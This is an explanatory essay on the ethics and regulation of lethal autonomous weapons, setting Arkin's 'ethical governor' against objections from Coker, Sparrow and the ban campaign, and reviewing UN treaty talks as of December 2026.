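Suppose an armed robot comes round a corner and meets a man. Its software is 97 per cent certain that he is an enemy fighter, and the threshold is 90 per cent. There is no hospital or shrine nearby, and the robot's orders are to attack enemy fighters in the building. Whether it fires now depends on whether the software has also registered that he has surrendered or is out of the fight. If it has, Arkin's program changes his status to non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. If it has registered neither, the governor finds an obligation to fire and no prohibition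 against it, and the robot shoots him.

Someone has to decide in advance, without seeing this man, how certain the software must be that he is surrendering. Half-raised hands might give a figure of 50 per cent. If the engineers require 90 per cent, as they did for identifying an enemy, the robot will kill many people who surrender awkwardly. If they require only 20 per cent, it will spare nearly all of them, but enemies will soon learn to half raise their hands. A soldier in the doorway might notice that the man's arm is broken, or that he keeps glancing at the rifle, without needing a rule about either.

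Arkin has a good answer. The robot does not have to protect itself, so the engineers can choose a low number. The robot can come closer, tell the man to push the rifle away, and wait. If he grabs the rifle and fires, the army loses a machine. It would be unfair to ask a frightened twenty-year-old soldier to take that risk. The advantage shrinks if soldiers are following the robot into the room, because the man could shoot them.

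Even if the robot held fire, Coker would have thought something was missing, because the robot would have compared two numbers rather than shown mercy. A soldier who holds fire has weighed the danger to himself and his friends against a stranger's life, and he can explain his choice afterwards.

The wounded man would probably not care. He might well prefer a robot that reliably holds fire to a soldier who is capable of mercy but may not show it. Coker wrote in The Spectator that a group of Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an unarmed robot vehicle at the end of the first Gulf War. They presumably expected mercy from the people who had sent it.

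### Right conduct

Coker's most philosophical reply contrasted right conduct with optimising, but as a criticism of Arkin's machine it is only half true. The search for the least harmful weapon is optimisation, and Arkin's team called its estimate of the carnage utilitarian. But a prohibition overrides any result of that search. The governor may not accept a release point that damages the hospital, however important the convoy is. Such prohibitions form a code of right conduct, which also covers prisoners.

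If Coker meant that a machine cannot follow such a code, the governor is a reasonable counterexample, at least when it has the facts. If he meant that following a code does not make a machine good, he was right, but Arkin never claimed that it did. In that case, Coker is changing the subject from what happens to the prisoner to what kind of being guards him. People may care about that too, but it does not justify accepting more prisoner deaths.

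Coker also makes a better objection in the T.wai essay, though only in passing, that logic can be dangerous "because it is devoid of common sense". This objection concerns how the machine would behave, and the half-raised hands show why it matters.

### Who programs the conscience

Coker's remark that a robot's conscience would depend on whether "you or the Russians" had programmed it is a serious objection to Arkin's design. The governor enforces whatever rules are in its memory, and its designers let operators switch off individual constraints. A government could decide that every man of military age in a rebellious district counts as a combatant, and its robots could then massacre them without breaking a rule. The two-key permission would stop a rogue lieutenant from changing the rules, but not a ministry that holds both keys.

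Armies write rules for soldiers too, and soldiers have carried out massacres under orders. But those rules don't fully determine a soldier's conscience. Some soldiers refuse or report criminal orders, which may be the victims' last protection. The Iraq survey suggests this protection is weak, but a robot that always obeys its program would remove it altogether.

Arkin's case therefore depends on an army that wants to obey the law. In such an army, a robot that cannot feel anger might well protect civilians better than soldiers do.

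MountainRunner argued against Arkin that rules based on the laws of war might be too permissive in conflicts where perceptions matter more than facts. In the taxi simulation, for example, the governor permitted the strike, but in a real town the passengers' deaths could turn the population against the army that killed them.

### Machines less intelligent than people

Coker's warning about leaving key decisions to unintelligent machines applies no matter who programs them. In the 2018 article, Coker pointed out that the authority to make life-and-death decisions is enough to make a robot extremely dangerous.

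This reply addresses Arkin's claim directly, and Arkin accepted much of it. He listed the "daunting problems" that remained, including how to tell combatants from non-combatants and how to turn treaties into something a machine can use. But the objection weakens as machines improve, while the question of who writes the rules remains. General intelligence may also be the wrong measure, since a machine could be excellent at recognising a surrender and hopeless at everything else.

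*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls Arkin's case for moral gains from autonomous weapons by far the most compelling, but warns that parts of his architecture are already dated. A replacement that had learned from thousands of examples might recognise half-raised hands better than any rule a programmer could write, but it might not contain a list of prohibitions that an inspector could read, as Arkin's governor does.

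Arkin's claim is comparative, so a fair test would compare how often the software and well-trained soldiers wrongly opened fire in the same ambiguous scenes. It would have to include false surrenders and cases where the rules themselves are bad. A high score on cases where everyone agrees about the facts would be weak evidence of how the software would handle the man against the wall.

Arkin did not want armies to field such weapons before they were ready, but he called a ban premature in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest post for IEEE Spectrum. He suggested that if the weapons could reduce casualties, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He preferred a moratorium while researchers worked on the open questions, followed by a careful, gradual introduction. He returned to the subject in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Arkin,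 2017), published in a United Nations collection. In 2019, he and six co-authors published an article on "reasonable" regulation of autonomous weapons.

He also welcomed software that would advise human soldiers on ethics, which could meet some of Coker's concerns. The governor only blocks actions, so it could also check a shot proposed by a person. A soldier with such a device on his weapon could not fire on a hospital that the device had recognised, but he would still have to decide whether to fire at all and would be responsible for that decision. He would also still be in danger, and could not safely wait as long as a robot could for the wounded man to push his rifle away.

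## The case for a ban, and why Coker stood apart from it

Arkin called a ban premature in response to a campaign that had grown quickly. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*, a 2014 essay supporting the campaign, traces the idea to the physicists Juergen Altmann and Mark Gubrud, who proposed a prohibition in 2002. Few diplomats took notice until November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published the report *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in April 2013. Within seven months, governments had put the subject on the agenda of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members had already restricted landmines and banned blinding lasers.

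### The campaigners' case

*Losing Humanity* argued that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform and only their behaviour identifies them. In one example, a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only a person running towards it and two people with guns.

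Better machines would weaken this argument, but the campaigners also make an argument from dignity that does not depend on error rates. The weapon processes a person as a set of sensor readings that match a target profile, and kills them without anyone having considered whether that particular person should die. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* links to the campaign's material on "digital dehumanisation", its name for technology that reduces human value in this way.

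One objection is that a landmine or a shell fired over the horizon also kills people whom nobody has considered. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Artillery is a harder case for the campaigners, since a gunner may know very little about who is under the shell, but somebody still chose where and when it would land. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon chooses only a kind of target and an area to search, so the difference is one of degree, and it grows with the size of the area and the length of the search.

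Campaigners also say that accountability fails, a complaint Stanciuc (2026) makes in the title of *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. This is the responsibility gap with an added legal difficulty. Courts convict commanders for a subordinate's crime if the commanders knew or should have known of it, but a machine cannot commit a crime.

A resolution in the UN General Assembly also warns about the effects of many armies owning such weapons. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), these include an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. Arkin's ethical governor does not address these risks, because an arms race could happen even if every weapon obeyed the law.

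### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow, who had earlier argued from responsibility, tried to give the intuition about dignity a stronger justification in *Robots and Respect* (2016). After reviewing two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, he first conceded that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted domains, is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. One of Coker's examples, the American vessel Sea Hunter, suggests why. It can look for submarines for months with nobody aboard, in waters where there are few civilians to hit.

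Sparrow's own argument starts from the rules of conduct in war, which he thinks rest on respect for the enemy as a person. Killing can be compatible with that respect if the killer recognises the enemy as a person. A machine does not recognise anyone as a person, so on this view letting it decide to kill wrongs the enemy even when the enemy is a lawful target.

Sparrow admitted that the foundations for calling such weapons evil in themselves are "weaker than critics have sometimes maintained", though he thought them strong enough to support a prohibition. His argument is probably weakest in how it treats the officer who launches the weapon. She is a person, and may have thought hard about the enemy before launching it. Sparrow has to explain why her respect for the enemy does not count, when it would if she had fired a cruise missile.

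Coker could easily have made this argument. Respect for the enemy was part of his warrior's ethic, but he treated it as something the fighter loses, while Sparrow argues that the victim is owed it. A reader unmoved by the decline of the warrior might still accept Sparrow's version. But Sparrow concluded that states should prohibit the weapons, and Coker did not.

### What each body wants, and what counts as autonomous

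In 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The campaign at first wanted immediate national moratoria, followed by a global ban. Both now favour a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulate the rest.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that attack people. For all others it wanted limits on the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use near civilians, with a person able to intervene. It has never sought a complete ban. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the committee's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called in August 2026 for a legally binding instrument.

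What a ban would cover depends on its definitions, as the Harpy drone shows. The Red Cross would let armies keep the Harpy because it attacks radars, but would restrict where and for how long it could loiter. It would ban a similar drone that hunted people. By Coker's stricter definition, the Harpy is not fully autonomous, even though the T.wai essay says that it acts "without human permission". A treaty that used Coker's definition would not ban any weapon that armies own.

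Governments have noticed that such definitions are useful. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China said that an unacceptable autonomous weapon would, among other things, be impossible to stop once started and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. China could therefore support a ban without giving up any weapons. Coker had no such motive, but his strict definition may help to explain why he felt less urgency than the campaigners, who thought autonomous weapons already existed.

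### A choice, but no going back

In 2013 Coker wrote that the future "is not a destiny, it is a choice". He urged people to be vigilant about what they build, and mentioned *Losing Humanity* with approval as an attempt to understand where robotics was leading. In the same essay he wrote that robots were on the march and "there is no going back". He called their arrival "a Rubicon which we have decided to cross".

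The two statements are compatible if Coker meant that people had already chosen to have military robots but could still choose which ones. That would leave room for a treaty. He neither backed nor rejected one in the 2013 essay or his two 2018 pieces, and no other statement by him on the question has surfaced.

A year after those pieces, he seems to have been fairly confident that people would stay in charge. *Will War still need us?* (2019), the University of Oxford's page for a recorded interview, describes a conversation about why people would probably keep control of war even when machines could make life-and-death decisions. Someone who expects this has less reason to demand a ban. This view is more hopeful than his 2018 warning about handing key decisions to unintelligent machines, though he could expect people to keep control and still worry about what would happen if they didn't.

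Campaigners would have objected to the claim that there is "no going back". The E-International Relations essay argues that defenders of the weapons hide a political choice by calling them inevitable, as Thucydides called the Peloponnesian War inevitable. It contrasts Thucydides with Aristophanes, in whose comedy *Lysistrata* the women of Greece organise to end the same war. The roboticist Noel Sharkey likewise called the weapons "evitable".

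The ban on blinding lasers supports Sharkey's argument, since states agreed to it in 1995, before any army regularly used such lasers in war. But those lasers were far less useful to armies than drones that can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links.

The campaigners were closer to Coker on emotion than either side seems to have noticed. The essay criticises Arkin's hope for robots without fear or vengefulness as part of an old habit of treating emotion as feminine and unreliable. Coker also thought that emotion had kept war humane, though he mourned a very martial kind of man.

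### Is human control worth keeping?

Campaigners say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. In his 2018 article, Coker explained that the Red Cross and the campaign use the phrase to mean the "manual over-ride switch". He added that people keep control when they take ultimate responsibility for their actions and do not let a computer choose whom or what to target.

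The second part of this is close to what campaigners mean, but the switch is only a small part of what they want. They also want the person in charge to understand what the weapon will treat as a target, know what else is in the area, and have time to think. Someone who supervises forty drones and gets two seconds' warning of each attack has very little control, even with a switch. The Red Cross's proposed limits on area and duration serve the same purpose, because they let the person who launches a weapon foresee what it is likely to hit.

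Coker's main objection was that control is a "contested concept" and that its loss "has been a permanent feature of war". As evidence, he cited the same human failings as Arkin, including revenge, dehumanising the enemy and unclear orders. He added in the 2018 article that people suffer from groupthink and make up their minds too early because natural selection gave them minds for taking sides rather than for getting things right.

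The list mixes different kinds of control. A soldier who shoots a prisoner in revenge has full control of his rifle, though he has lost control of himself or his officers have lost control of him. The campaign is asking for control over weapons. Most of Coker's examples show that people who have this control may still commit crimes, which no campaigner denies, but they do not show that the control is an illusion.

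Campaigners reply that human failure is a reason to improve human control over weapons, not to reduce it. Armies can train soldiers, give clearer orders and punish offenders, and the ethics training in Iraq suggests that such efforts help. Several of these failings would also persist if machines did the fighting. An army that dehumanises its enemy will build that attitude into its target profiles, and giving a vague order to a computer does not make the order clearer.

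Coker had a better point about speed. He wrote that as the tempo of battle increases, people are increasingly liable to information overload. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by a program called Lavender, mostly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army disputed the account. If it is accurate, a person approved every strike and could have over-ridden the program. Campaigners would say that this was not meaningful control. Coker could have answered that armies at war will always be under pressure to loosen control in this way, and that a treaty would have to be strong enough to withstand that pressure.

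### Logic without common sense

In the T.wai essay, Coker suggested that the most dangerous thing about killer robots is probably that they are logical, whereas people are rational, and that logic lacks common sense. He added that this "is not an argument that the campaign against them often makes".

That is wrong if taken literally. The case of the mother and the toy guns is an argument about common sense, and it comes from the report that Coker had praised in 2013. In its commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the Red Cross says that judging whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians is a matter of "common sense and good faith". According to E-International Relations, Sparrow, Sharkey and the philosopher Peter Asaro described the weapons in their early papers as a threat to soldiers' empathy, mercy and wisdom.

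Coker was closer to being right if he meant that consistency is dangerous. Campaigners fear a machine that misreads the scene or does something nobody expected, which is why the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable weapons. On that reading, Coker feared a machine that never varies. A frightened soldier who mistakes a toy for a rifle makes one mistake, but a thousand drones with the same software may all make it, each behaving exactly as its tests predicted. A ban on targeting people would cover such a weapon, but limits on unpredictability would not.

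### Where things stand in December 2026

Support for a treaty is broad. When the General Assembly voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons in December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among the 15 that abstained. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of the latest resolution, in autumn 2026.

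These votes are not binding. States could write binding rules in the CCW, but it works by consensus. In early September 2026, its 128 members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. By then, more than 70 states considered the expert group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

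In November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates at the convention's review conference in Geneva for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, and most states agreed.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A binding "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. In the text at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, states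 would only "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions.

They have until 2028. In the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short. Any one member can block the result, so Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now seek it elsewhere. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined that treaty.

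The United States has become more hostile to international rules. A Pentagon directive issued within days of *Losing Humanity* in 2012 required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2023 revision kept the phrase. The directive restrains the Pentagon but does not forbid autonomous weapons. The United States neither opposed the 2024 resolution nor abstained. A year later it joined Russia in opposing two wider resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Israel and Russia as opponents of the latest talks.

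Accounts differ on how widely armies already use such weapons, partly because definitions vary. Deen writes of their growing deployment in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and civil wars in Africa. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in select instances but had not been widely rolled out. Many of the drones described as autonomous in Ukraine steer themselves only on the final approach to a target that a pilot has already picked. UN experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters. The experts did not establish that any of these drones had chosen and killed someone by itself.

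People still seem to choose most targets, as Coker expected in 2019, although jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a strong reason to let the drones choose.
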